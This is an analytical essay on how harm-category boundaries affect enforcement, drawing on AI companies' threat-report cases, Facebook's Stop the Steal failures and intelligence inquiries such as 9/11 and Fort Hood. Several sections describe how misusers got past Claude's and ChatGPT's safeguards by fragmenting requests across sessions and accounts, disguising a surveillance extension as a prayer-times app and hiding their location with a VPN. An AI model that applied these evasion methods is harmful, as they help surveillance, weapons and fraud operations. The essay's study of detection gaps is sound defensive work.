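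The other five cases are just as varied. A Russian espionage group gained access to victims' live camera streams. A French-speaking hacker loaded tens of millions of stolen records into a website where anyone could search by name for people linked to a political movement. An Iranian opposition network profiled people inside Iran. An operator whom Anthropic links to officials of the United Arab Emirates kept personal files on 18 members of the European Parliament. The fifth is an Iranian surveillance case, GTG-34007.

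Anthropic sometimes files similar conduct under different categories. The Russian espionage group and GTG-30006 both wrote malware to spy on people, but the report puts the Russian group in its cyber chapter and GTG-30006 in its surveillance chapter. The difference may reflect the targets, which were mostly foreign governments for the Russian group and Iranians inside Iran for GTG-30006. Either choice is reasonable, but someone looking for all the spyware in the report would have to read both chapters.

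Anthropic's investigators noticed that these actors crossed types of harm, since they described both types in each case. In the S2T case, they cited the rules against surveillance and against networks of fake accounts. But Anthropic says how it found the activity in only three of the 13 cases. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, provided the tip about the Central African Republic, and Anthropic found two influence operations through its own investigations.

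For the other ten, outsiders can't tell which harm Anthropic found first. Anthropic also doesn't report how long most of these actors had been active. The divided-evidence view predicts earlier flags in other categories, but Anthropic doesn't report any.

### An Iranian case file with an "action" tab

GTG-34007 is one of the few mixed cases in which Anthropic says what its safeguards did not block. Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two linked units that it associates with Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit had seven departments and offices across the provinces, and claimed to have watched and profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. The other worked from Qom.

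The units shared no staff or code, but both fed a central system called Arman. Each person's file in Arman contained their national ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, along with a tab labelled "action".

The first unit gave Claude part of Arman's source code and had it build a web interface for the system. It also analysed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The Qom unit used Claude in place of an engineering department. Its main product was a Firefox extension that looked like a prayer-times tool but collected people's identities from major social networks. Anthropic also lists a phishing page for national IDs, a tool for finding the owner of a phone number and a bot for filing mass complaints on Telegram.

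Claude refused explicit requests to profile people or write propaganda, but Anthropic says its safeguards failed to block many of the requests for surveillance software.

Sorting by harm could explain this if, for example, specialists in hacking and surveillance had each dismissed the extension as the other's responsibility, but Anthropic reports nothing like that. Its rules already covered both phishing and surveillance, so a gap in the policy does not explain why the units got through.

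Dual use explains some of the tools better than others. A web page that displays someone's name, ID number and history could belong to a hospital or a court, and ordinary caller-ID apps look up who owns a phone number. But dual use is a weak explanation for a prayer-times app that secretly collects identities, or for a page that imitates an official site to steal national ID numbers.

Whether requests were judged alone or in context probably mattered too. A request to fix one button in Arman might look harmless, while the surrounding code would show a field for a person's beliefs. GTG-30006 is a clearer example. That actor spread his work over 16 organisations, each with a single user on a free account, and split it into web-development jobs that looked harmless on their own. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the work came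 in fragments over later, smaller sessions.

Single requests were hard to judge because they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes, and reviewing too little at once made it harder to tell which. The main gap in the safeguards was within one harm category, where they worked against requests to profile someone but often failed against requests to build software for profiling.

The case of the consultant in Mali whose system kept running after his ban showed much the same weakness. He used Claude to build a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. The platform could also write an intelligence file on any phone number, and he had the warrant check for that feature switched off by default. A request to disable a warrant check is hard to mistake for routine engineering. But the case involved only surveillance, so merging Anthropic's surveillance team with another team would not obviously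 have helped.

### A purchasing manager in Moscow

Even less of GTG-27006's activity looked dangerous. The user described himself as a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, and Anthropic concluded that he was buying goods for Russian government and defence customers. He used Claude to find suppliers, write requests for quotes in English, Chinese and Russian, and draft official tender documents.

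He wanted many items, including German magnetometers (which measure magnetic fields), several thousand solar wafers of the kind that spacecraft use, oxygen systems for aircrew, and encryption equipment. He had also won a contract to build a hospital for a unit of the Russian National Guard. Browser agents collected prices and links for about 40 items per tender and copied the results into spreadsheets.

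The manager said the magnetometers were for civilian biomedical work. He planned to buy them through a distributor in China, and his emails to suppliers identified the buyer only as a research organisation. Claude also helped him work out how much each middleman would add to the price.

Anthropic says such cases are particularly hard to detect because each request, such as looking up a supplier or asking for a quote, seems mundane by itself. A reviewer who saw the whole account, rather than single requests, could compare the biomedical story with the oxygen systems, the encryption equipment and the military customers.

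But the account also contained briefings in which the manager told his director that the arrangements were a way around European trade controls and called the intermediary country a "sanctions-neutral jurisdiction". A classifier trained to recognise sanctions evasion might have caught one of these briefings from its text alone. Anthropic does not say whether it had such a classifier.

Harm categories may have mattered more here than in the Iranian case. Evading trade controls is not one of the seven harm areas, and Anthropic filed the case under conventional weapons, although the list of goods includes no weapons. A weapons classifier would be unlikely to flag solar wafers. A fraud classifier would flag attempts to cheat people out of money, but these suppliers were going to be paid. If nobody at Anthropic was responsible for trade controls, the list of harm areas itself created the gap,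 but this is a guess.

He was also in Russia, where Anthropic does not offer Claude, and used a VPN to hide his location. If Anthropic had known where he was, it could have closed the account without deciding what the magnetometers were for.

### Splitting the work also beats a single category

In four of the 16 surveillance and weapons cases, Anthropic explicitly says that its safeguards stopped some prohibited requests but not others. Two of these four cases, GTG-34007 and GTG-30006, span more than one area.

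One of those is a group of weapons engineers in northern Yemen. They used several copies of Claude at once to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. They hid the software's purpose and split the work across sessions so that no single session would reveal it. They also test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, because within hours they asked Claude what had gone wrong.

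The other case involved Chinese police and state security offices that monitored dissidents. Claude refused to produce a weekly report on people the authorities considered troublesome, but when prompted again it wrote guidance that named ten citizens to be brought under "control". In a related operation, it complied over many sessions without any intervention.

Four cases are far too few to show whether crossing types of harm makes an offender harder to stop. They do show that people can get past the safeguards by persisting or dividing up the work, even when all their misuse is of one type. The dating-app studio also got what it wanted from Claude, though its misuse was limited to fraud.

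### A full catalogue that missed the main thing

The hacking study by Guru and colleagues tests MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue that sorts the steps of an attack instead of the harm it causes. The hackers behind the banned accounts used 482 different techniques, covering all 14 of the catalogue's tactics, from studying a target to damaging it. Every recorded action had a place in the catalogue, so it works well as a record of what the hackers did.

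The number of techniques an actor used was only a weak guide to how dangerous the actor was, as measured by the study's 0-to-100 risk score. The correlation was 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect match. The median actor used 16 techniques, and several low-risk actors used more techniques than the espionage group that scored 100.

That group stood out because it used an AI agent to run most of the attack, and ATT&CK had no label for that. A company's list of harms could have the same weakness if it has a category for each act an extortionist commits but no way to record that the hacking, the threats and the fake profile are all aimed at the same victim.

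The existing ATT&CK labels did provide some useful information about risk, though. The strongest marker of a high-risk actor was lateral movement (getting from one compromised machine to others on the same network), which has an ATT&CK label. The 54 actors who used Claude for it had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

The case for a missing label also rests largely on one espionage group. Actors who let an AI agent do most of the work tend to score highly anyway, because the score counts the model's contribution. But the problem has since become more common. In its September report, Anthropic describes three other actors whose agents attacked several victims at once for hours or days with little supervision: the ShinyHunters affiliates, GTG-50020 and the French-speaking hacker.

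Anthropic is developing ways to detect attacks that an AI agent carries out over many steps, and is talking to MITRE about extending the catalogue, but it has kept the old labels. A similar approach to offenders who cross harm types would keep the harm categories and also flag accounts where several of them appear together.

### What OpenAI has found

OpenAI has also found offenders who cross categories. In the contents list of its June 2025 report, it gave one of the ten cases the double heading "Social engineering meets IO". Social engineering means tricking people into giving away information or access. Double headings have not become the norm. For example, OpenAI gave only one label to the Chinese police account behind the "cyber special operations" reports.

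That user's colleagues grouped their more than 100 tactics by purpose, such as shaping a story, putting psychological pressure on a critic or exploiting a platform's rules, according to status reports he asked ChatGPT to polish. In one operation, they spread a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone to convince people that the dissident Jie Lijian had died. In another, operators posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that his statements had broken the law.

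One of these themes could easily cover several of OpenAI's rules. To pressure a supporter of Taiwan, the operators said they had used more than 50 fake accounts to post hostile comments, sent him terrorist images and filed false complaints about him. An AI company might classify these acts as an influence operation, harassment and fraud, but the operators evidently saw them as a single campaign against him.

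OpenAI found traces online that matched several of these claims, so the user probably wasn't inventing everything. By his own figures, fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms received more than 300 shares or comments, which suggests that the work often had little effect. As with the hackers, the number of tactics an actor combines is a poor guide to how much harm he does.

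OpenAI does not explain why the account was still open about two weeks after ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi. Its investigators may have been watching the account, or one refused request may not have been enough to bring it to their attention. The request was plainly covert political manipulation, so OpenAI did not need to combine categories of harm to see that it broke the rules.

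OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two more Chinese networks. The first posed as Americans from various backgrounds and complained that data centres were pushing up electricity bills. It also tried to generate insults against the exiled dissident Li Ying, but the model refused to write personal attacks. The second posted cartoons about US tariffs and attacked Chinese dissidents in comments.

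A user in the second network also asked ChatGPT to design a system to monitor "key persons" on social media, save their videos and send out warnings. ChatGPT wrote about 500 words on storing and managing the data but offered no ideas for collecting it. This answer was more careful than many the Iranian units received, though advice on storage still gives some help to someone building such a system.

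Under the rule applied to Anthropic's cases, the first network stays within influence and the second crosses from influence into surveillance. Of the seven cases in OpenAI's February report, only the Chinese police account clearly crosses. The "virtual targeting" case is doubtful, because it could be the start of spying or just clumsy recruitment. Two clear cases out of nine is a smaller share than among Anthropic's cases, but the comparison means little because there are so few cases and the companies selected them so differently.

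Some operations combine very different activities that all serve one type of harm. In *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, Antoniuk (2026) describes a Russian campaign in Latin America that set up a fake research centre, created fake leaked documents and hired local researchers, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. All of this served to manipulate public opinion, so one influence specialist could reasonably handle the whole case.

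The same is largely true of most scams. In its account of the Cambodian network, OpenAI says it "routinely" sees criminals switch between types of scam or combine them. This is a good reason for one team to handle both romance scams and fake investments, but it is little help in deciding whether fraud and hacking should share a team. The signs of human trafficking are the only clear evidence that the Cambodian network crossed categories.

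Requests for help with office work can reveal scammers. In another Cambodian network, a user asking for tax advice gave his occupation as "scammer". A fraud classifier that detected only messages to victims could easily have missed him.

### The thieves behind the images

A Microsoft case shows that a network can cross categories even if no single member does. *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), from Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, describes a group the unit calls Storm-2139. Members collected customers' login details that had been exposed online and used them to get into AI services, including Microsoft's. They altered what the services could do and sold access to others, along with instructions for making harmful content such as nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

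Microsoft divided the group into creators, who built the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them; and users, who made the images. The people who stole access and the people who made sexual images might therefore have been different. A company that dealt only with the images would leave the supply of stolen access in place, while replacing the stolen keys would not by itself deal with the people making the images.

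According to Microsoft's court complaint, the company noticed in July 2024 that someone was using customers' keys to generate content that broke its rules. It discovered that the keys were stolen only after investigating. The first flag had therefore pointed to innocent paying customers, and Microsoft found the network only because its investigators then looked into who was actually using the keys.

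## How social media platforms dealt with harms that crossed their rules

AI companies seldom publish cases of offenders they missed. A more candid account of such a failure comes from Facebook. In early 2021 an internal task force studied how the company had handled "Stop the Steal", a movement built on the false claim that Donald Trump had won the 2020 US presidential election. Some of its supporters joined the crowd that stormed the Capitol on 6 January 2021. The task force posted its findings on an internal message board in March, apparently by mistake, and BuzzFeed News published the full text a month later.

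The task force blamed part of the failure on the boundaries between Facebook's rules. No AI company seems to have publicly blamed a failure on the boundaries between its own rules. The task force was writing for colleagues, so it had little reason to flatter the company. But it may have been quick to see a network problem because its job was to study harmful networks. Facebook told reporters that the document was "not a definitive report" and came from one of many teams, according to BuzzFeed News' *Hindsight Is 20/20*.

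### Groups judged one at a time

The first Stop the Steal group on Facebook appeared soon after the polls closed. It lasted less than a day and gained 361,292 members, according to *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol* (2023), a draft by staff of the congressional committee that investigated the attack. Facebook had no rule against undermining an election with false claims, but it removed the group because of calls for violence, in a "spirit of the policy" decision. Supporters quickly set up replacements. By the end of November there were 321 Stop the Steal groups, and Facebook had acted against 43.

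Facebook judged each replacement group or page separately, and could remove one only after its violations passed a threshold. Most individual posts and comments broke no rule. For example, moderators had no grounds to remove a post claiming the election had been stolen, even if other members of the group were calling for violence.

Nearly 43 per cent of Stop the Steal groups contained at least five items that Facebook classed as violence or incitement, compared with 0.89 per cent of all its groups on political and civic subjects. Some of that gap may reflect size, since a group with more posts is more likely to contain five such items.

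Facebook also had trouble adding violations together. It records a violation as a strike, and before the election it had cut the number of strikes needed to remove a group from five to three. A related set of events used the name "Storm the Capitol". Facebook designated the two differently (a designation is a formal decision to treat a movement or organisation as dangerous), and the task force wrote that staff therefore "couldn't count strikes". It did not explain how this happened, but presumably a strike under one name did not count towards the total for the other, so organisers with two strikes under each name would have stayed below the limit of three.

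The task force concluded that the "seams between policy areas made it harder to have a unified effort". Staff had dealt with parts of the problem separately but had not stopped the movement as a whole. The task force's members had seen the records, and their conclusion reflects the view that sorting harms by type divides the evidence.

However, the problem with strikes may have come too late to matter much. The task force did not date it, but described a wave of Storm the Capitol events alongside the attack itself. If the two designations interfered with each other only then, that cannot explain why Facebook took no action against 278 groups in November.

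### The people who sent the invitations

The task force found that 67 per cent of people who joined Stop the Steal groups came through an invitation, and that 0.3 per cent of inviters sent 30 per cent of the invitations. Among the top inviters, 137 had each invited more than 500 people, and 88 of them also ran other Stop the Steal groups. Removing one group therefore achieved little, because the same people could recruit members for another.

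Several clues to these organisers were unrelated to any type of harm. Of the 137 organisers, 125 had probably disguised where they lived, and nearly three-quarters had more than half of their friend requests refused. Neither clue violated a rule on hate speech or violence, and a classifier for those harms would not have detected either.

The task force also picked out 6,450 users who posted the most, and in the most varied terms, about a stolen election. It found that 4,025 of them (62 per cent, though the report says 63) were directly connected, meaning that they had exchanged messages or responded to one another's posts. The task force took this as a sign of a cohesive movement, but did not compare these users with the heaviest posters in other groups, such as those for Joe Biden's supporters or a football club, who might be just as well connected. The 77 per cent figure for the wider network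 is even weaker evidence, because the task force built that network by adding people the heavy posters had interacted with.

Much of the growth was also ordinary. A third of members joined without an invitation, and 82 per cent of inviters invited fewer than ten people.

These findings are at least as much about Facebook judging one group at a time as about its harm categories. Facebook could have merged all its policy teams and still missed the organisers if it had kept judging each group separately. It could also have traced every organiser and still been unable to add up their strikes. The task force wanted to fix both faults, and its evidence does not show which did more damage.

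### What else went wrong

Facebook's classifiers missed most violations. One employee wrote in 2020 that when the company set its hate-speech detection to be right 95 per cent of the time, it found about 1 per cent of the hate speech. At that rate, a group with three strikes might have committed three hundred violations. A strike count shared across types of harm would have included only the violations Facebook detected.

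Facebook also lacked a rule on election claims, a separate fault that better cooperation between its existing policy teams would not have fixed. According to the committee's staff, Facebook employees could not act on the movement's main message, so they waited for groups to collect strikes for other offences.

Some managers also wanted Facebook to act. Samidh Chakrabarti, who led the civic integrity team responsible for elections, proposed a working group on the false claims. He later wrote that Guy Rosen, the vice president for integrity, had said that even studying the problem would "just create momentum and expectation for action". Brian Fishman, who ran policy on dangerous organisations, wanted the company to be more aggressive because the groups shared many members with militia pages it had already removed. Facebook declined to designate Stop the Steal under a rule it had used against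 the conspiracy movement QAnon. The committee's staff attributed much of this caution to fear of angering Republican politicians.

Fishman's advice fits poorly with the divided-evidence view. The task force wrote that Facebook recognised a single movement only after the attack, yet Fishman, a senior manager, had already connected it with the militias. Getting the company to agree seems to have been a bigger obstacle for him than a lack of evidence.

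In December, Facebook withdrew many of the emergency measures that had slowed the spread of harmful posts. It also divided the civic integrity team's work among three teams, saying that this would spread the team's lessons through the company. The civic integrity team had come closest to being responsible for this kind of problem, so Facebook broke it up at a bad time. ProPublica found that removals slowed noticeably in the nine weeks before 6 January. But all 321 groups already existed by December, so the reorganisation cannot explain the first month.

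Facebook rejects the idea that its choices caused the attack. Its spokesman Andy Stone told NPR that the attackers and those who encouraged them were responsible, according to Michigan Public's *How the 'Stop the Steal' movement outwitted Facebook*. The divisions between policies seem to have helped the groups survive, but they were probably not the main cause. Even without those divisions, either the missing rule or the reluctance to act would alone have left most groups in place.

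### The Patriot Party as a test

After the attack, some of Trump's supporters tried to found a Patriot Party to rival the Republicans. This time Facebook's staff compared the new groups with the militias, hate groups and Stop the Steal networks they had already mapped. The task force considered this one of its most effective measures, because the party might have looked less harmful if viewed on its own.

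Engineers then made Patriot Party posts harder to share, made its groups less visible and restricted the people who sent the most invitations, according to *Facebook increasingly suppresses political movements it deems dangerous*, a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted by Fox Business. The party never grew as large as Stop the Steal, "in large part because of the lessons we learned", the task force wrote.

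A great deal else had changed, so that is not good evidence for analysing different harms together. The growth figure for the Patriot Party comes from the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, as reported by McCoy (2021).

| | Stop the Steal | Patriot Party |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Staff judged groups separately | Staff compared groups with known networks |
| Designation | Facebook declined to designate it before the attack | Facebook designated it |
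| Emergency measures | Facebook withdrew many in December | Facebook restored many after the attack |
| Leaders | Well-known activists, with Trump repeating the claim | Mostly lesser-known people; Stop the Steal's leaders may not have wanted to desert the Republicans |
| Growth of one large group | 361,292 members in under a day | More than 105,000 members in eight days |

Only the first row is about combined analysis. The designation alone might explain the different outcome, since it gave staff the rule they had lacked in November. The new party may also have been less popular. The task force noted that its most enthusiastic promoters failed to get less active users to adopt the name.

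Stop the Steal and the Patriot Party overlapped less than the success story implies. Among the groups Facebook acted against, only 1.1 per cent of Stop the Steal members had joined a Patriot Party group, and the two sets of groups shared three of roughly 1,000 administrators. The task force also conceded that enforcement against Stop the Steal may have helped the Patriot Party grow by removing its competition.

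Facebook did not stop everything either. The Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* found members of Patriot Party groups openly recruiting for local militias, which Facebook had banned. But Larry Glenn, the treasurer of one Patriot Party organisation, told the Journal that his group had been growing largely because of Facebook and went dormant after the company removed it. Facebook could clearly shut down an organisation that depended on it, but it is much harder to tell whether it needed to combine its evidence first.

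### New rules for cases that did not fit

Facebook (now Meta) kept adding rules as it met behaviour that the old ones did not cover. Its best-known rule, against coordinated inauthentic behaviour, responded to operations like Russia's in 2016 and targets networks that deceive people about who is behind them. Most Stop the Steal organisers used their own names. Joan Donovan, then a researcher at Harvard, told BuzzFeed News that the company failed to act against them partly because it insisted on fakery as the test for action.

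| Rule | What it added | Early example | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated inauthentic behaviour (reports since 2017) | Judges deception, whatever the content | Foreign influence operations | In force; the network no longer has to aim mainly at manipulating public debate |
| Militarised social movements and violence-inducing conspiracy networks (2020) | Covers movements that have not yet committed violence | QAnon and US militias | A rule on "Violence Inducing Entities" has similar wording |
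| Coordinated social harm (2021) | Covers real users who organise to break rules repeatedly | Querdenken, a German movement against Covid restrictions | Renamed "Coordinated Violating Networks"; absent from the latest threat report's list of topics |
| Brigading (2021) | Covers people who join forces to harass or silence someone | An anti-vaccination network in Italy and France | Still on Meta's list of security threats |
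| Mass reporting (2021) | Covers joint false complaints meant to get someone's posts removed | A network targeting critics of Vietnam's government | Still banned, but the written rule is about inauthentic accounts |

Facebook's rule on coordinated social harm comes closest to pooling violations of different types. In *Removing New Types of Harmful Networks*, Gleicher (2021), then Facebook's head of security policy, argued that a network's total harm can far exceed that of any single post or account. The Querdenken network had repeatedly broken the rules on health misinformation, incitement, harassment and hate speech. Under this rule, Facebook removed the network's core accounts together but did not ban the movement.

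This also helped against organisers who evaded enforcement by spreading their violations over several accounts, so that none collected enough strikes, or by encouraging others to break rules while breaking none themselves. But staff found "social harm" too hard to define, and the rule's new name tied it to violations of existing policies. Meta used the rule against a network in the Philippines that claimed credit for defacing websites and taking them offline (Meta, 2022).

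Gleicher (2021) wrote in *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* that adversarial networks "don't strive to neatly fit our policies". Nimmo and Hutchins made much the same point more than a year later. Yet most of Meta's remedies were further categories, which had gaps of their own. The Vietnamese network relied mainly on real and duplicate accounts. The current rule in Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* forbids using inauthentic accounts to misuse the reporting system, so it might not cover a group of real people who misuse it, though the rules on harassment could still apply.

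Facebook's written rule on conspiracy networks became stricter. In 2020 Facebook banned these movements from organising on its services but let other users praise them. Meta (2024) put Violence Inducing Entities in its second tier of dangerous organisations and said it removed posts glorifying them.

By August 2026, Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) had chapters on AI security, fraud, coordinated inauthentic behaviour, terrorist organisations and surveillance for hire, but none on real users who organise to break several rules. Meta may still enforce its rule against such groups without writing about it, and it says on its security page that it removes each network "as a whole, rather than removing them piecemeal". It again sorts what it publishes by harm, with networks as the unit inside each category.

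### When the network is a political movement

Founding a political party did not break Facebook's rules. Glenn said that his colleagues had worked to take down posts that broke them, but that the company removed their group anyway. People whose posts Facebook only made less visible would not have known unless Facebook told them, so they had nothing to appeal against. Matt Perault, a former policy director at the company, told the Journal that "predictive, behavioral censorship seems fraught".

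The task force had similar doubts. It noted that a human rights campaign may also use mass invitations to grow quickly. It accepted that each person's speech about the election was protected, but considered the movement as a whole harmful. It asked what to do "when a movement is authentic" but harmful, and left the question open.

In *Facebook suspends accounts of German Covid-19-deniers* (Verfassungsblog, 2021), the legal scholar Amélie Heldt objected that coordinated social harm had not existed as a category until Facebook enforced it against Querdenken. She thought punishing people for belonging to a network called for case-by-case decisions. But the action looked fairly proportionate to her, because the accounts had already broken other rules and Facebook had removed only a limited number of them.

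Facebook did some of both things she distinguishes. It added up one network's proven violations, punishing conduct it had already forbidden, but it also suppressed a movement because of where its ideas might lead, which is much more dangerous. In April 2021, five months before it announced the new rule, Facebook was already experimenting with ranking Querdenken posts lower in news feeds and stopping many users from getting notifications about them, according to Fox Business. The company did not consider the wider movement a chronic rule-breaker.

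Rules about movements can also catch the wrong people or shift with politics. The Intercept (2020) criticised Facebook for removing antifascist pages along with those of far-right militias. The Intercept (2026) reports that Meta has tended to follow the federal government's terrorism labels closely. In September 2025, Trump designated antifa, which has no leaders, a domestic terrorist organisation. A company that adopts such labels could end up treating a large part of the government's opposition as one dangerous network.

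Some Facebook employees preferred limits that applied to everyone. Kang-Xing Jin, a senior manager, argued for slowing the spread of all viral posts, which would not require anyone to decide which movements were harmful. John Hegeman, who then oversaw news feed recommendations, replied that most viral posts were fine and that slowing them would make people visit less often. Facebook did apply a neutral limit to invitations, capping them at 100 per person per day, but the Stop the Steal groups still grew substantially.

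### What an AI company could use

An AI company has no friend requests or group invitations to map, and its users mostly talk to the model instead of to each other. It therefore could not reproduce the finding about the 0.3 per cent and has to connect accounts through less direct traces.

Recent cases at Meta suggest that such traces can work on a large scale. Meta removed more than 500,000 accounts and pages that used AI-generated pictures to find victims for gift-card fraud. The accounts and pages appeared to come from many countries, but a small number of devices ran a disproportionate share of them. Meta also removed about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts created in Pakistan. These had posted almost nothing for a classifier to score, but their Hindi names were combinations that a native speaker would be very unlikely to use, and their registration records looked odd. An AI company also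 has registration records, but it would need to allow for schools and libraries, where many innocent people share a computer.

Meta also runs a chatbot, and its figures show that a detector for one kind of harm reveals little about people who commit several kinds. Over about a month, nearly 92 per cent of the Meta AI prompts flagged by its cyber classifier involved developing exploits, and fewer than 5 per cent involved social engineering. A prompt could count under several headings, but all of them were types of cyber misuse, so the figures cannot show how many of the same people were also planning fraud or harassing someone.

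Meta says it may act against users who are especially persistent. One user repeatedly used the chatbot to make a fake Meta security alert more convincing, removing emojis and adding a device and location. Each edit was trivial, so a reviewer would have needed to see the whole sequence to understand it, but would not have needed evidence from a second harm category.

The problem with strikes applies most directly to AI companies. An AI company would need to keep the shared count of violations suggested earlier and have its reviewers record violations consistently. The task force found that different enforcement processes had labelled cases differently, which made it hard to tell when a banned organiser had returned. An AI company with the same fault could link two accounts correctly but still be unable to reconstruct what their owner had done.

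AI companies have much less reason to copy the rules about movements. Stop the Steal did its harm by bringing people together in public, and a private conversation with a chatbot rarely does that. To enforce such a rule, an AI company would also have to infer its users' politics from their conversations. If one operator runs a hundred accounts to produce propaganda, the company can link the accounts and apply its existing rule on influence operations.

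## What intelligence failures show about divided organisations

Official inquiries into terrorist attacks often have access to witnesses and internal files, which outsiders studying an AI company lack. They have produced some of the most detailed public records of organisations that held evidence about a dangerous person and did not act on it. But spy and police agencies usually divide their work by country, legal power and field office as well as by type of harm, so their failures are only a partial guide to what goes wrong inside an AI company.

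### Two hijackers the CIA had identified

In late 1999 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, came across three men called Khalid, Nawaf and Salem. Its analysts suspected at least two of them belonged to "an operational cadre". According to the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, the official account of the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NSA did not think it was its job to find out who they were. It saw itself as serving other agencies, such as the CIA.

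The CIA identified Khalid al-Mihdhar, learned that he had a US visa and followed him to a meeting of al-Qaeda members in Kuala Lumpur in January 2000. It lost him and Nawaf al-Hazmi in Bangkok. In March it learned that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles, but it put neither man on a watchlist, and the news did not reach the FBI. Both men settled in San Diego under their own names.

The 9/11 Commission describes four occasions in 2001 when the CIA, the FBI or both could have looked again at the two men. At a meeting in New York that June, analysts showed photographs from Kuala Lumpur to FBI agents investigating the bombing of the warship USS Cole. A CIA analyst in the room knew about Mihdhar's visa but did not mention it. He later said he was not authorised to answer the agents' questions about CIA information.

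The agencies finally put Mihdhar and Hazmi on a watchlist in late August. The FBI gave the search to one inexperienced agent and marked it as routine. An analyst misunderstood the rules separating intelligence from criminal work, and told one of the Cole investigators that he could not join the search because he worked on criminal cases. Less than three weeks later, Mihdhar and Hazmi helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

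The September 11 attacks are the strongest case here for the divided-evidence view. One agency watched foreign threats, another investigated crimes at home, and the hijackers crossed from the first agency's territory into the second's. But the 9/11 Commission thought it was too narrow to describe the problem as one of "information sharing" or "connecting the dots". In each of its examples, "no one was firmly in charge of managing the case" and able to call on every agency for help.

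Better sharing would not have fixed everything. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center had no list of warning signs for an attack using hijacked planes, such as suspected terrorists learning to fly large jets. The 9/11 Commission concluded that the warning system was therefore not set up to pick up an FBI report in July about flight students in Arizona, or the arrest in August of Zacarias Moussaoui, who had behaved suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota. The CIA's leaders were told about Moussaoui in a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but they had no list of warning signs to help them interpret it.

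### Fort Hood and the two FBI offices

On 5 November 2009 Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, killed 13 people and injured as many as 43 at Fort Hood in Texas, according to congressional testimony by Winter, who worked on the inquiry. The FBI asked William Webster, a former director of both the FBI and the CIA, to lead the inquiry, and his commission reported in 2012.

Hasan had first written to the radical cleric Anwar al-Aulaqi in December 2008. The FBI's San Diego office, which was investigating Aulaqi, read the message. After a second arrived on 1 January, it asked the Washington office to look into Hasan, who worked at a military hospital there. The Washington officer waited 90 days, the longest the rules allowed, and then made only a cursory check, according to Mother Jones' *Internal Documents Reveal How the FBI Blew Fort Hood*.

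The FBI's Washington office decided that the messages fitted Hasan's academic research, so the FBI opened no formal investigation, Dawn reported. Washington officers also thought that interviewing him would reveal that the FBI could read Aulaqi's messages, according to a passage quoted in *The William Webster Report*, the blogger emptywheel's notes on the inquiry. They decided against speaking to his superiors because it might harm his career. The San Diego office was furious, Hettena recounts in *San Diego FBI, Nidal Hasan, and the Webster Report*, but neither office interviewed him.

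Hasan kept writing. In one message he argued that Hamas had no choice but to hurt innocent people. The San Diego staff intercepted this too, but their database did not automatically link messages from the same sender, and they did not realise that the later messages came from the man who had worried them in December.

Everyone involved worked on terrorism, so sorting by harm was not the problem. The offices disagreed about how seriously to take one man, and neither clearly had the authority to decide. According to a US Department of Justice summary, Webster recommended written rules on who is responsible when one office sends a lead to another and on how to settle disputes. The failure to link the messages was a separate fault, much like an AI company failing to link two accounts. An AI company could have both problems within a single fraud team.

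### A plot that the new centre missed

After September 11, the United States created the National Counterterrorism Center to bring together what its agencies knew about terrorism. The center's analysts could read reports from the CIA, the FBI and the NSA. It had been running for about five years when Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a Nigerian, boarded a flight from Amsterdam to Detroit on Christmas Day 2009 with a bomb in his underwear. The bomb caught fire but did not explode, and passengers and crew overpowered him.

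Abdulmutallab's father had warned the US embassy in Nigeria in November that his son had fallen under the influence of extremists in Yemen. Separately, the NSA had intercepted talk of a Nigerian whom al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen was preparing for an attack, and had part of his name. The centre's database listed Abdulmutallab among about half a million other people, but nobody put him on the no-fly list or cancelled his visa.

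The Senate Intelligence Committee listed 14 failures in the summary of its report, published in May 2010. It found that the centre was not organised well enough to do its job, and that no agency considered itself responsible for tracking and identifying every terrorist threat. Analysts were also concentrating on what the Yemeni group might do inside Yemen. A White House review had reached a similar conclusion in January 2010, blaming the failure mainly on how agencies had analysed the information, most of which they had shared.

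A company that gives every reviewer access to every flag could fail in the same way. A busy reviewer who doesn't have to check an account's other flags will often judge only the flag in front of him.

The plot is still an imperfect test of pooling information, because the CIA had failed to send out one report on Abdulmutallab and some FBI analysts' computers were set up in a way that kept them from opening relevant files. One failure also does not show that the centre was useless. Three months earlier, US agencies had stopped Najibullah Zazi's plan to bomb the New York subway after intercepting an email.

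### A danger with no ideology

The Southport attack is the closest parallel to the problem of sorting by harm. On 29 July 2024, a 17-year-old murdered three girls at a children's dance class in the English town and wounded eight other children and two adults. His schools had referred him three times to Prevent, a government programme that tries to stop people becoming terrorists. Police assessed each referral and closed all three without passing them to Channel, a panel of local agencies that offers voluntary support.

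The first referral, in December 2019, described a 13-year-old who had admitted taking a knife to school about ten times and had looked up school shootings in class. Six days later he returned to his old school with a kitchen knife and attacked a pupil with a hockey stick. Prevent officers closed the case at the end of January, apparently without seeing the results from his devices or the school's record of his searches. In 2021 the police closed two more referrals, one about Instagram posts on Colonel Gaddafi and the other about his interest in the IRA, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and a terrorist attack in London.

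In *Prevent Learning Review*, an official study of how Prevent handled the Southport case, Jenkyn (2024) found that the lack of an ideology was the central theme of all three decisions. He thought the first referral should have gone to Channel. A minister told Parliament that "too much focus was placed on the absence of a distinct ideology", according to ITV News' *Government's Prevent scheme closed Southport killer case 'prematurely'* (2025).

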